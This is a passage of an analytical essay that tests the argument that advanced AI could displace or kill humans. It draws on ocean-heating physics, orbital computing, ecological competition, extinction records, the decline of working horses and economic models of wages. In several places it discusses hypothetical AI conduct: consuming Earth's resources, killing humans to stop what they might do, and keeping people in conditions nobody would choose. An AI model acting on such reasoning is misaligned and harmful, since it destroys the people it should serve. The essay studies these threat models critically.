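Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI might use up the Earth before turning to the rest of the solar system because it would start here, near what *If Anyone Builds It* calls "vast oceans waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant". They add that the AI could turn the Earth's matter into probes, and that sparing the planet would delay it.

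Warming all the water in the oceans by 1 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. An AI that released 5 × 10¹⁴ watts of heat would need about 350 years to do that, even if all the heat went into the water and none escaped. Boiling the oceans away would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, or nearly 700 years of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. To do it in a decade, an AI would have to use energy nearly 70 times as fast as the Earth receives it from the Sun.

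Boiling the oceans would only postpone the heat problem. Steam would carry the heat into the atmosphere, where the water vapour would trap more, and the planet can permanently lose heat only by radiating it into space. So boiling the oceans would be most useful to an AI that wanted to compute very fast for a short time before leaving Earth, and the heat would kill people long before the water boiled. An AI in less of a hurry could still conveniently cool its machines with cold seawater, without boiling it.

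If most of the early growth happens on Earth, the heat calculation supports Christiano's view that fast industrial growth threatens humans more than a Dyson swarm does. An industry that doubled every year from the level of today's data centres would release enough heat to warm the Earth by 12 °C in about 19 years, well before Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would block most of the Sun's light. Carbon dioxide, toxic waste or the loss of farmland could kill people sooner.

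If the AI built most of its industry on Mercury, it would add little heat to the Earth, and the first serious threat might instead be the loss of sunlight.

### Moving to space

An AI would have good reasons to leave the Earth early. A solar panel in orbit can receive nearly seven times as much sunlight as one at an average site on the ground, partly because the right orbit is almost always in sunlight. Machines in orbit also radiate their heat into space instead of warming the air, so Balbi and Lingam treat moving industry off the planet as one way to avoid the heat limit. If an AI's power use on Earth grew to ten doublings above that of today's data centres and all further growth happened in space, its waste heat on Earth would stay at about 0.1 watts per square metre. That would warm the planet by less than 0.1 °C, even with climate feedbacks.

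Companies have begun to test computing in orbit, but only on a tiny scale. On 1 October 2026 Google launched the first prototype of its Project Suncatcher, a satellite with four of the company's AI chips. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that the satellite generates only about a kilowatt, enough to run one chip at a time for roughly 20 minutes. Google has used it to run a language model. The start-up Starcloud had put an Nvidia data-centre chip into orbit a year earlier.

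SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has posted that around the end of 2028 it will probably start launching more computing power each month than goes into service on the ground. In its investor documents, SpaceX warns that its orbital data centres might never be commercially viable.

Google's head of data-centre energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said in November that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. She also said that the real bottleneck on Earth was permits rather than power. A technician on the ground can swap out a faulty chip, but an outside expert in Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* estimates that jobs such as servicing hardware are ten or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex in orbit.

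Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that an orbital data centre with one megawatt of computing would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and about 2,500 square metres of radiators, according to Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. It would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes in total. At that weight, moving today's 55 gigawatts of data centres into orbit would require launching two to three million tonnes.

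The chips would also wear out or become obsolete. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* reports Turyshev's estimate that one gigawatt in orbit would need 12,000 tonnes of new computing equipment a year. Launching it would take 10 to 13 flights a week by SpaceX's Falcon 9, about four times its current rate, or 2.3 by the company's much larger Starship.

Many of these objections concern what companies can afford with present rockets, and they would matter less to an AI that could build its own rockets and robots. Launch energy would be a smaller obstacle for it than building the rockets, panels and chips. Lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least about 33 megajoules, and present rockets burn roughly ten times that in fuel. On Turyshev's figures for weight, an orbital data centre would therefore use as much energy in four to eight months of running as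 it took to launch. Until the AI could make the equipment in space, it would have to make it on Earth, using ores, factories and power that people also need.

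## Whether species disappear because they are inefficient

People who doubt that an AI would remove humans often point out that humans don't wipe out other species for using energy badly. In one ecological theory, a slightly less efficient species disappears through competition, but only under narrow conditions. Such competition explains few recorded extinctions, so the theory is weaker evidence for the inefficiency argument than it first appears.

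### Competitive exclusion

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one of them died out. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations don't interbreed, live in exactly the same way and share the same territory, the one that multiplies even slightly faster eventually replaces the other completely.

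Hardin compares this to a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes away $1 million, in proportion to their balances. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money. The bank's withdrawals represent the limits of food and shelter, and the interest rates represent how efficiently each species produces offspring.

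This could take a very long time. If the two depositors started with equal savings, the one with the higher rate would hold 99% of the money after about 47,000 years. With rates of 2% and 3%, it would take about 470 years.

Efficiency in Hardin's sense also differs from efficiency in engineering. A rabbit that digested grass badly would still count as efficient if it left more young than its competitors.

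It can be hard to predict which species will survive, even in a laboratory. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one. Under some conditions, the result varied even though Park's team kept everything as constant as they could.

Hardin didn't think observations could disprove the principle taken on its own. If two similar species go on living together, an ecologist who believes in the principle will look for a difference between them that everyone had missed. Hardin knew this reasoning could become circular. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which says how a body moves when no force acts on it, although in practice some force always does. The principle is therefore more useful for working out why two species coexist than for predicting that one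 will vanish.

### Tilman's rule

The American ecologist David Tilman replaced "multiplies faster" with something easier to measure. As Simha et al. (2022) state his rule, when several species compete for the same resource, the species that can persist on the lowest level of that resource outcompetes the others. Ecologists call this level *R*\*.

Suppose two algae live in a tank and need phosphate. Each alga's growth rate rises with the amount of phosphate in the water, *R*, but levels off at a maximum of μ. It reaches half that maximum when *R* equals *K*. If the alga dies at a rate *m*, its population holds steady when growth balances death:

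μ*R* / (*K* + *R*) = *m*

Solving for *R* gives

*R*\* = *mK* / (μ − *m*)

In this example, both algae die at a rate of 0.2 a day. The fast alga has a μ of 1 and a *K* of 4, so its *R*\* is 0.2 × 4 / 0.8 = 1 unit of phosphate. The slow alga has a μ of 0.6 and a *K* of 1, so its *R*\* is 0.2 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.5 units. The table shows how quickly each population grows or shrinks at three levels of phosphate.

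| Phosphate in the water | Fast alga, net growth rate per day | Slow alga, net growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1 unit | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 units | −0.09 | 0 |

In fresh water with plenty of phosphate, the fast alga outgrows the slow one. Both use up phosphate as they multiply. When the level drops below 1 unit, the fast alga starts to die off, while the slow one keeps growing until the level reaches 0.5. From then on, the fast alga's population halves about every eight days, and after three months less than a thousandth of it is left.

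The formula doesn't include how much phosphate each alga uses to make a new cell, so technical efficiency doesn't affect which alga wins in this model. If the slow alga needed twice as much phosphate per cell, with the same growth and death rates, it would still win, but the tank would hold fewer of its cells.

The fast alga dies because the slow one leaves it too little phosphate to live on, not because the slow one attacks it. An AI could kill people in a similar way if it took so much farmland or fresh water that they couldn't live on the rest.

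Biologists have disagreed about how well experiments support Tilman's rule. In 2005 Miller and colleagues reviewed 13 experimental papers and counted eight for the rule and five against. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?* (2007) re-examined the same 13 and counted 12 in favour and one that didn't meet the conditions for a proper test. But nearly all the support comes from bacteria and plankton, as Ju and DeAngelis point out in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* (2008). Applying the rule to large mammals would go well beyond this evidence, and applying it to machines would go further still.

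### Why many competitors coexist

Most lakes have many times more species of algae than scarce nutrients. If competition always worked as it does in the tank, there would be at most one species for each scarce nutrient. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson drew attention to this puzzle in 1961.

One reason competing species can coexist is that they can run short of different things. Tilman grew two species of diatom, algae with glassy shells, together in the laboratory. *Asterionella* could live on less phosphate than *Cyclotella*, which could live on less silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate was the scarce nutrient for both, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate was. At ratios of the two nutrients in between, each species ran short of a different one and both survived.

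Habitats also vary, so a plant that loses on damp ground may win on a dry slope nearby. Even on uniform ground, a weak competitor can survive if it reaches empty patches before stronger competitors do. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models this kind of coexistence.

Disturbance can interrupt competition before one species eliminates another. In the tank, the fast alga outgrows the slow one whenever phosphate is above 3.5 units. If storms kept stirring up phosphate in a lake, the fast alga might recover each time before it died out.

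Predators can reverse the result. If a small animal that ate only the slow alga raised that alga's death rate from 0.2 to 0.4 a day, the alga's *R*\* would rise from 0.5 to 2, and the fast alga would win. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, crowded out other species, and the number of species fell from 15 to eight.

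The mathematics is also less strict than ecologists once thought. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs of exclusion all assumed that growth rates rise in a straight line as resources increase. Growth that levels off, as in the tank, breaks that assumption.

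People and an AI would be incomplete competitors, because both would use land, water and energy but only people need food and breathable air. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a more efficient AI would exclude humans. It doesn't rule that out either, since people would die if an AI took nearly all of just one resource they need to survive.

### What has driven species extinct

The most thorough comparison of the causes of biodiversity loss is *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, by Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022). They screened 45,162 studies, read 575 in full and used 163 that compared at least two of five causes: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. They ranked the causes by how each fared in direct comparisons with the others, rather than by how many studies found each one responsible,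 because some causes get far more research than others.

Changes in land and sea use ranked first among the causes, followed by direct exploitation and then pollution. The biggest changes in land use were the expansion and intensification of crop and livestock farming, and exploitation mostly meant fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. The overall difference between the top two causes was not statistically significant, but on land, land use change clearly ranked first. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second.

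Nearly 30% of the comparisons contradicted the ranking, and the evidence covers vertebrates much better than plants or insects. The evidence also covers many kinds of damage, including shrinking populations, and few of the studies included data from before 1970.

The causes rank differently in records of complete extinctions. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that invasive species are a listed cause for 261 of 782 extinct animal species and 39 of 153 extinct plant species, which makes them the most frequent cause for both groups. Jaureguiberry and colleagues found invasive species significantly less damaging than land use or exploitation.

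The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* describes an analysis by the biologists Saban and Wiens of 912 species that died out over the past 500 years. Invasive species on islands caused most of those losses, but habitat destruction is the main threat now. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* reports that about three-quarters of the 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species) in a related analysis had lived only on islands.

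None of these causes has much to do with how well a species uses energy. An orangutan that digests fruit efficiently still loses its habitat when its forest is cleared for an oil-palm plantation.

### Whether introduced competitors cause extinctions

Invasive species do most of their damage by eating native species, though a newcomer could also win by making better use of the same food. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, found that introduced predators had caused many extinctions of native island animals, while competition from introduced plants had caused few extinctions of native plants. The New York Times (2008) reported that, in their analysis of vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders, four-fifths were due to introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats. "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Sax told the newspaper. A competitor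 may displace a native species from only some of its habitats.

In New Zealand, 2,069 introduced plant species now grow wild, about as many as the country's native plant species, yet botanists have documented only three native plant extinctions. Sax and Gaines found nearly the same one-to-one ratio of introduced to native plant species on oceanic islands generally. If introduced plants usually pushed out the plants they competed with, these islands should have lost far more native species.

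The ecologist Mark Davis had reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 review. He found many extinctions caused by introduced predators and diseases but surprisingly few that anyone could attribute to competition. He suggested that competition may be less dangerous, or may just take longer to cause extinctions.

In Hardin's bank, the losing depositor would still have 1% of the money after 470 years, even with a full percentage point between the two rates. Many introduced plants arrived less than 200 years ago, so they may yet cause more extinctions. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* presents a model in which a newcomer that has escaped its natural enemies, and that people keep bringing in, can eventually drive similar native species extinct locally. The natives gradually become rarer first, and extinction is most likely when something else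 is also changing their environment. The count of three plants lost in New Zealand may therefore rise, but a model is weaker evidence than a record of actual extinctions.

Competition clearly displaced a species in the citrus groves of southern California. Growers there control red scale, an insect pest, with tiny wasps that lay their eggs on it. In the late 1950s entomologists released a wasp called *Aphytis melinus*. Within a few years it had replaced a related wasp, *Aphytis lingnanensis*, across the hot inland valleys, though *A. lingnanensis* survived near the coast. Later research offered an explanation that resembles Tilman's rule. *A. melinus* can produce daughters on smaller scale insects, so it can keep breeding when large ones are scarce.

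In other cases, the cause is less certain. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause* used two years of garden experiments to test whether an American cocklebur was displacing its Old World relative, which has almost disappeared from its native range. The Old World plants grew less and produced fewer ripe fruits beside the American ones. Competition is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though garden experiments can't show what happened across a continent. On Mauritius, native day geckos have disappeared where a larger gecko from Madagascar has settled, at some sites in less than 12 years. The larger gecko chases them away from flowers and tree sap, but it may also eat them, and *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* does not establish the cause.

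### Cattle, dogs and bison

If humans removed animals for being inefficient, cattle would be a likely target. Shepon and colleagues calculated in 2016 that American beef returns only about 3% of the energy in the cattle's feed as food for people, compared with about 13% for chicken. Some of what cattle eat is grass that people can't digest, so not all of the lost energy could have fed people directly. But a farmer who wanted to produce as much food energy as possible from good cropland would never choose beef.

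Yet cattle have a greater total mass than any other kind of mammal, including humans. The table shows rounded estimates of mammal mass published by Greenspoon and colleagues in 2023.

| Mammals | Total weight in million tonnes |
|---|---|
| All livestock | 630 |
| Cattle alone | 420 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |
| Dogs | 20 |

The world's livestock together weigh about 30 times as much as all wild land mammals. Dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, though most produce no food. Farmers breed cattle because people like beef and milk enough to pay for them, and people keep dogs mostly because they like dogs.

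The American bison is an even better comparison, because it is a close relative of cattle and eats much the same grass. During the nineteenth century, hunters reduced the bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand. The United States now has more than 85 million cattle. A difference in digestion can't explain this. Ranchers owned their cattle and had a reason to keep the herds going, whereas any hide hunter who spared a bison left it for the next hunter to shoot.

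Inefficiency could still harm cattle in the long run. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that people are trying to grow meat in laboratories and thinks the cow population might collapse if they succeed. The 3% figure would then matter, because a product that needed much less feed could be much cheaper, though people would have to like it as much as beef. Inefficiency endangers an animal kept for its output when humans find a cheaper source of the same output.

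Population size is also a poor measure of how well a species is treated. Farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before they are two or three years old, though cattle can live to about 20. An AI that found humans useful might likewise keep many of them in conditions nobody would choose.

### What predicts which species humans eliminate

We can predict a species' chances of survival better from whether it lives on land that humans want than from how efficient it is. The two leading causes of biodiversity loss on land are humans using species' habitats and humans using the organisms themselves, and both can happen without anyone disliking the species.

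Whether a species disappears also depends on how easy it is to kill. Matthews (2026) notes in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* that human-caused extinctions on islands have disproportionately affected larger-bodied species. Large animals tend to breed slowly, and they are worth more to hunters. Island species that evolved without mammalian predators are especially vulnerable, because they have little defence against them and nowhere to escape to. Rats, by contrast, have survived centuries of poisoning and trapping.

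Being valuable to humans protects a species when someone can profit from keeping it alive, as with cattle, but puts it at greater risk when hunters can profit only by killing it before others do. Steller's sea cow was a huge, slow marine mammal of the North Pacific whose meat sailors praised. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known animals by 1768.

These conclusions come from comparing cases, not from a statistical analysis. Jaureguiberry and colleagues ranked what humans do to species but didn't test whether efficient species survive better.

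Humans have also exterminated some organisms on purpose. Vaccination campaigns ended smallpox by 1980 and rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, by 2011. People wanted to get rid of both viruses because they spread so efficiently. Yudkowsky attributes a similar safety motive to an AI, which would kill humans because of what they might do.

The reply about other species is therefore right that humans don't usually eliminate species for being inefficient. But it shouldn't reassure anyone, because species disappear for other reasons that could apply to humans too, such as living on land that is wanted for something else.

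The claim that a forest is an inefficient use of land for people who want palm oil is Yudkowsky's argument from opportunity cost. It applies even to an orangutan that wastes nothing, so it doesn't support the inefficiency argument.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Humans have so far eliminated only a small share of other species. In the past 500 years, less than 2% of mammal genera died out, as did less than 0.5% of all the genera in the analysis that Science News describes. If an AI treated humans as humans have treated the average genus, our chances of survival might look good.

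But extinction counts leave out most of the displacement, because a species can lose most of its numbers without going extinct. Greenspoon and colleagues later estimated that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals did then, and weigh about 60 million tonnes now. Humans are also unlike most species, which are small and live on things that people hardly use. Humans are large, occupy much of the best land and control nearly all of the power stations.

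Humans show restraint towards nature partly because they need it. Jaureguiberry and colleagues describe human well-being as dependent on ecosystems. A country that killed all its insects would lose the pollinators for much of its fruit, so exterminating beetles would harm people even if nobody cared about them. In the decision rule, the damage would raise *c* and the loss of useful work would raise *p*. An AI that ran on electricity wouldn't need pollinators, and it would need people only until machines could do their work.

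Many people also value wildlife for its own sake. Governments protect about a sixth of the world's land, and voters accept some loss of farmland and timber to protect it. An indifferent optimiser would have no such motive, though a real AI might not be completely indifferent.

As with Soares's cows, humans also don't yet have the technology to turn a beetle into something more useful, and hunting down every beetle would take a huge effort for almost no gain. Both obstacles could be much smaller for an AI with better technology, so the survival of beetles is poor evidence about what it would do.

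Other differences favour humans. Unlike dodos, people could recognise what was happening to them, warn each other and cut off an attacker's supplies. They also live on every continent, so they are much harder to wipe out than dodos, which lived on one island. And people decide which AIs to build, whereas no other species had any say in what humans would be like. But the same abilities would make people more of a threat to an AI than beetles are to humans.

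## What happened to horses, and whether trade would protect humans

Working horses fit the inefficiency argument better than wild species do, because their numbers collapsed once machines could do the same work for less. By 1950 the US horse population had fallen about 70% from its peak, and by 1960 about 85%. In the 1960s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers too. His warning seemed right when US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but the rate has mostly stayed far below that since. Whether he was wrong or just early depends on whether people could lose their work for the same reason horses did.

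### Why engines replaced horses when canals and railways had not

Before the internal combustion engine, better transport usually meant more work for horses. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, so some people expected canals to reduce the need for horses. But canals made haulage so much cheaper that people moved far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways were a more direct threat. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day were running in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But horses were still needed to take goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

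Trains couldn't plough a field or deliver coal to a house, and it took decades before tractors and lorries could. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the petrol tractors of the 1900s as behemoths that could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could work between rows and also power the equipment it towed. In the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

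| American farms with | 1940 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules but no tractor | 53% | 17% |
| Both | 19% | 20% |
| A tractor but no horses or mules | 5% | 38% |
| Neither | 24% | 25% |

Farmers' new investments were a better sign of horses' future than the number of farms still using them. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power that farms acquired each year, except in the worst of the Depression. Yet in 1940, more than half of farms still had animals and no tractor.

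### How the horse population shrank

Federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000, or 6%, of the 314,000 horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, though people often imagine that the displaced horses went to the glue factory. Other slaughterhouses may have killed more. The share slaughtered at inspected plants rose over the next decade or so but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor because they were attached to them.

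The population fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing the horses that died. American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules at the peak in 1918, and fewer than 3 million working animals by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a foal, and call the ratio "Dobbin's q". When the ratio is below one, a breeder loses money on each foal. By 1925 the price of a grown horse, after inflation, was less than half its 1915 level. They estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9%.

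By 1931 the US Department of Agriculture was reporting that breeders produced only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 by 1935.

A herd can shrink by half without any horse dying sooner than it would have anyway. If a fifteenth of the herd dies each year, it halves in about 20 years when breeders replace only half of those horses, and in about 10 when they replace none.

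A human population could shrink in the same way if people had fewer children. But owners decided which horses bred, and they wanted foals that would earn more than they cost. Most people don't have children as an investment, and nobody owns people or has to feed them. If people's work no longer covered their living costs, poverty would probably come before any fall in births.

The horses' disappearance also freed a great deal of land. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals ate the crops from about 27% of harvested American cropland. Their feed took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Horses and mules had also used 80 million acres of pasture, most of which farmers freed for other uses, chiefly raising cattle. Horses used a large share of a scarce resource, as humans would if an AI were confined to the Earth.

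### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Economists who doubt that machines could leave people without work often appeal to *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output by doing it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse than others at everything has a comparative advantage in something, and total output is highest when they specialise in it.

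The same was true of horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or do five ton-miles of hauling (moving one ton five miles, for example). A tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but ploughing an acre takes time in which it could have hauled 10 ton-miles. For the horse, the figure is only five, so it has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

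A farmer with three acres to plough can use the rest of the day for hauling.

| Arrangement | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor only | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs three acres, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Horse ploughs one acre, tractor ploughs two | 3 | 30 |

The best plan is to use the horse for ploughing, which adds 10 ton-miles a day compared with having no horse. If customers pay 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds a dollar a day in revenue. If it costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer makes 40 cents a day by keeping it.

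Now suppose anyone can hire another tractor for $2.50 a day. It can haul 50 ton-miles a day, so competition pushes the price of hauling down to about five cents a ton-mile. The horse still ploughs as well as before and keeps its comparative advantage, but it now adds only 50 cents a day. The farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, so a farmer who cares only about profit gets rid of it.

A farmer can use trade theory to work out which job to give a horse, but not whether the horse will earn its *subsistence cost*, the least that must be spent to keep it alive and able to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point when he says that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist.

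Tractors replaced horses even though the price of hay, after inflation, fell by about half between 1910 and 1930. One reason was that somebody had to look after a horse every day, including days when there was no work for it. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that in 1944, compared with 1917–21, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for animals. Nearly half of the time saved therefore came from not having horses to look after.

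Horses also became cheaper, which helped them compete for a while. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South, where cheap animals helped delay the switch to tractors. People might likewise keep their jobs for some time by accepting lower pay. But breeders would not keep raising horses that sold for less than they cost to raise, and people can't live for long on wages below subsistence.

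### Epoch AI's case that wages could fall below subsistence

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applies this reasoning to people in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) here as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that arise.

The argument uses a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Total output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A*, labour *L*, capital such as factories and roads *K*, and land *N*. With invented exponents, it might be

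*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁶ × *K*⁰·³ × *N*⁰·¹

The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together would double output. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = 0.6 × *A* × *K*⁰·³ × *N*⁰·¹ / *L*⁰·⁴

If AIs can do everything that people do, building more of them has the same effect as adding workers, so labour (*L*) rises and the wage falls. More capital and better technology raise the wage. But the supply of land is fixed, so even if capital grows as fast as labour, wages fall unless technology improves fast enough.

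| Change | Wage compared with now | Income from land compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | 16% | 16 times |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | 63% | 63 times |
| The same, with technology 1.6 times as productive | About 100% | About 100 times |
| A million times as much labour and capital | 25% | 250,000 times |

Epoch AI thinks capital could be the bottleneck in the near term, because doubling the American railway network would be much harder than doubling the world's computing power. But AGI might speed up invention enough to keep wages steady or raise them, possibly for many years.

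The long-run case depends on technology running into physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows and the number of AIs keeps growing, wages fall. In an economy of humans alone, wages would stop falling at subsistence level, because workers who couldn't afford food would die and labour would become scarcer. With AIs, wages could keep falling below that level, towards the cost of the energy an AI needs to do the same work. AIs that could make good use of farmland would also push up its price, making food more expensive.

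Matthew Barnett, who wrote the piece, guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal judgements rather than results of the formula. He allows for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The formula treats land as fixed, so moving industry into space could delay the fall in wages. Its most important assumption is that an AI can replace a person in any job at the same rate.

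### The case that people are not like horses

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to predict that robots will have a comparative advantage in everything. They are right, because being relatively better at one task means being relatively worse at another. They conclude that most workers will probably still have useful tasks to do, but they see a distinct possibility that some will need the government to top up their wages.

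Their stronger evidence comes from the Industrial Revolution, when factories wiped out handloom weaving in Britain quite rapidly after 1815 and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell. But the weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, jobs that hardly anyone had foreseen. Even David Ricardo, the economist known for the theory of comparative advantage, feared that machinery could "render the population redundant". Mokyr and colleagues say he was badly wrong about the overall demand for labour, and that economists today should be cautious about predicting the end of work.

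They also explain that the fears didn't come true because early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities and created demand for people to do the rest. Railways likewise replaced only some of the work horses did and created demand for the rest, until the tractor arrived. In a reply to their paper, Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that machines have begun to substitute for human brains as well as backs and hands. The remaining hope is that machines reduce the price of goods faster than they reduce the value of an ordinary worker's labour. If someone's pay halves while everything they buy becomes 75% cheaper, they can afford twice as much.

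Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, disputes the comparison between humans and horses. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they outperformed horses by about the same margin at every task. An AI, by contrast, might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so employers would do better to use it for programming and hire people as economists. He also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that people own the AIs and can spend the profits on goods and services from other people.

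Uneven abilities would help people find the right job but wouldn't guarantee them a living. The tractor in the example was five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and the farmer still got rid of the horse. If an AI costs *r* dollars a day to hire and does the work of *n* people at some task, employers who care only about output will pay a person at most *r*/*n* dollars for a day of that work.

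If AIs are scarce and each can earn $1,000 a day as a programmer, hiring one as an economist also costs $1,000 a day. A human economist who does half as much work could earn up to $500. But if companies can build as many AIs as they like and run each for $5 a day, competition brings the price down towards $5, and the human economist can earn no more than $2.50, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of about $3 a day. Tabarrok expects AIs to remain scarce enough to be worth saving for what they do best. His argument weakens as AI companies add more chips and electricity.

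People's ability to use tools will also help them only while a person with a tool does enough more than the tool alone to cover the person's pay. Customers who want a human are a more reliable source of work. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but top players still earn a living because people enjoy watching humans play. Horses have kept some work of this kind too. The United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than in 1960, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. But that was only about a fifth of the peak number on farms alone.

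### What recent economic models assume

Recent formal models disagree about wages largely because they assume different things about what people will still be needed for. Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If automation cuts that share from 60% to 50% but raises output per worker by 30%, the average wage rises by about 8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall.

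In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), automation raises output but could raise or lower wages. This result assumes that workers stay in tasks AI cannot perform. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) treats AI as something people make, so more productive AI draws workers into the AI industry and changes the wages of some groups relative to others. Neither assumption would hold if AIs could do every job, including building more AIs.

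In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) argue that the answer depends on how easily AI replaces people. They call AI "artificial labour" because it works like a person but companies can own it and make more of it. Adding more of it reduces total human earnings if it substitutes closely for human labour, and raises them if it substitutes poorly.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is higher the more readily employers switch between two kinds of labour when one becomes relatively cheaper. If human and artificial labour combine as Edhan and Hellman describe, capital is fixed, and a third of all income goes to capital, then more AI raises people's total earnings when the elasticity is below three and lowers them when it is above three. For example, if AI made the combined labour supply 100 times as large, people's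 total earnings would more than double with an elasticity of two, but would fall by nearly 80% if the two kinds of labour were perfect substitutes.

Tabarrok notes that the elasticity of substitution between workers with and without a college degree is just under two, which would put people on the safe side of the threshold if AIs resembled graduates in this respect. But nobody can yet measure it for an AI that does every job. People's earnings could also fall because AI may take over more kinds of task as well as becoming more plentiful. Edhan and Hellman find that near full automation, total earnings can shrink because fewer jobs need people, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. High pay for the remaining workers would then be poor evidence that most people were doing well.

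### Ownership, and who enforces it

A horse whose work no longer covered the cost of its feed depended on its owner's goodwill, because it owned nothing. People own nearly all of the world's land, power stations and companies, so many could live without wages. In the last row of the Epoch AI example, wages fall by three-quarters while income from land rises 250,000-fold. A farmer whose labour was worthless could rent a field to a solar company and buy food with the money.

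A tenant with no savings would have no such income and would face higher rents. The poorest half of the world's people own only about 2% of its wealth, so billions would depend on governments or charity. Epoch AI is broadly optimistic that investments, welfare payments and charity could let people live comfortably, but it does not rule out that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

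Workers may also lose some of their bargaining power. Companies now use people's savings as well as their labour. If automation cut wages too quickly, workers would save less, and there might be too little money to pay for more automation. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to finance further automation. After that, a fall in workers' savings would no longer slow automation.

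People would then depend even more on what they owned, including the AI companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers what would happen if the proceeds from AI stopped going to companies that humans own. A human economy might continue beside the AI one, using its own labour and capital, while its share of the total gradually fell to almost nothing. A tiny share of a vast economy could still feed everyone, but only if people kept the land and energy they needed.

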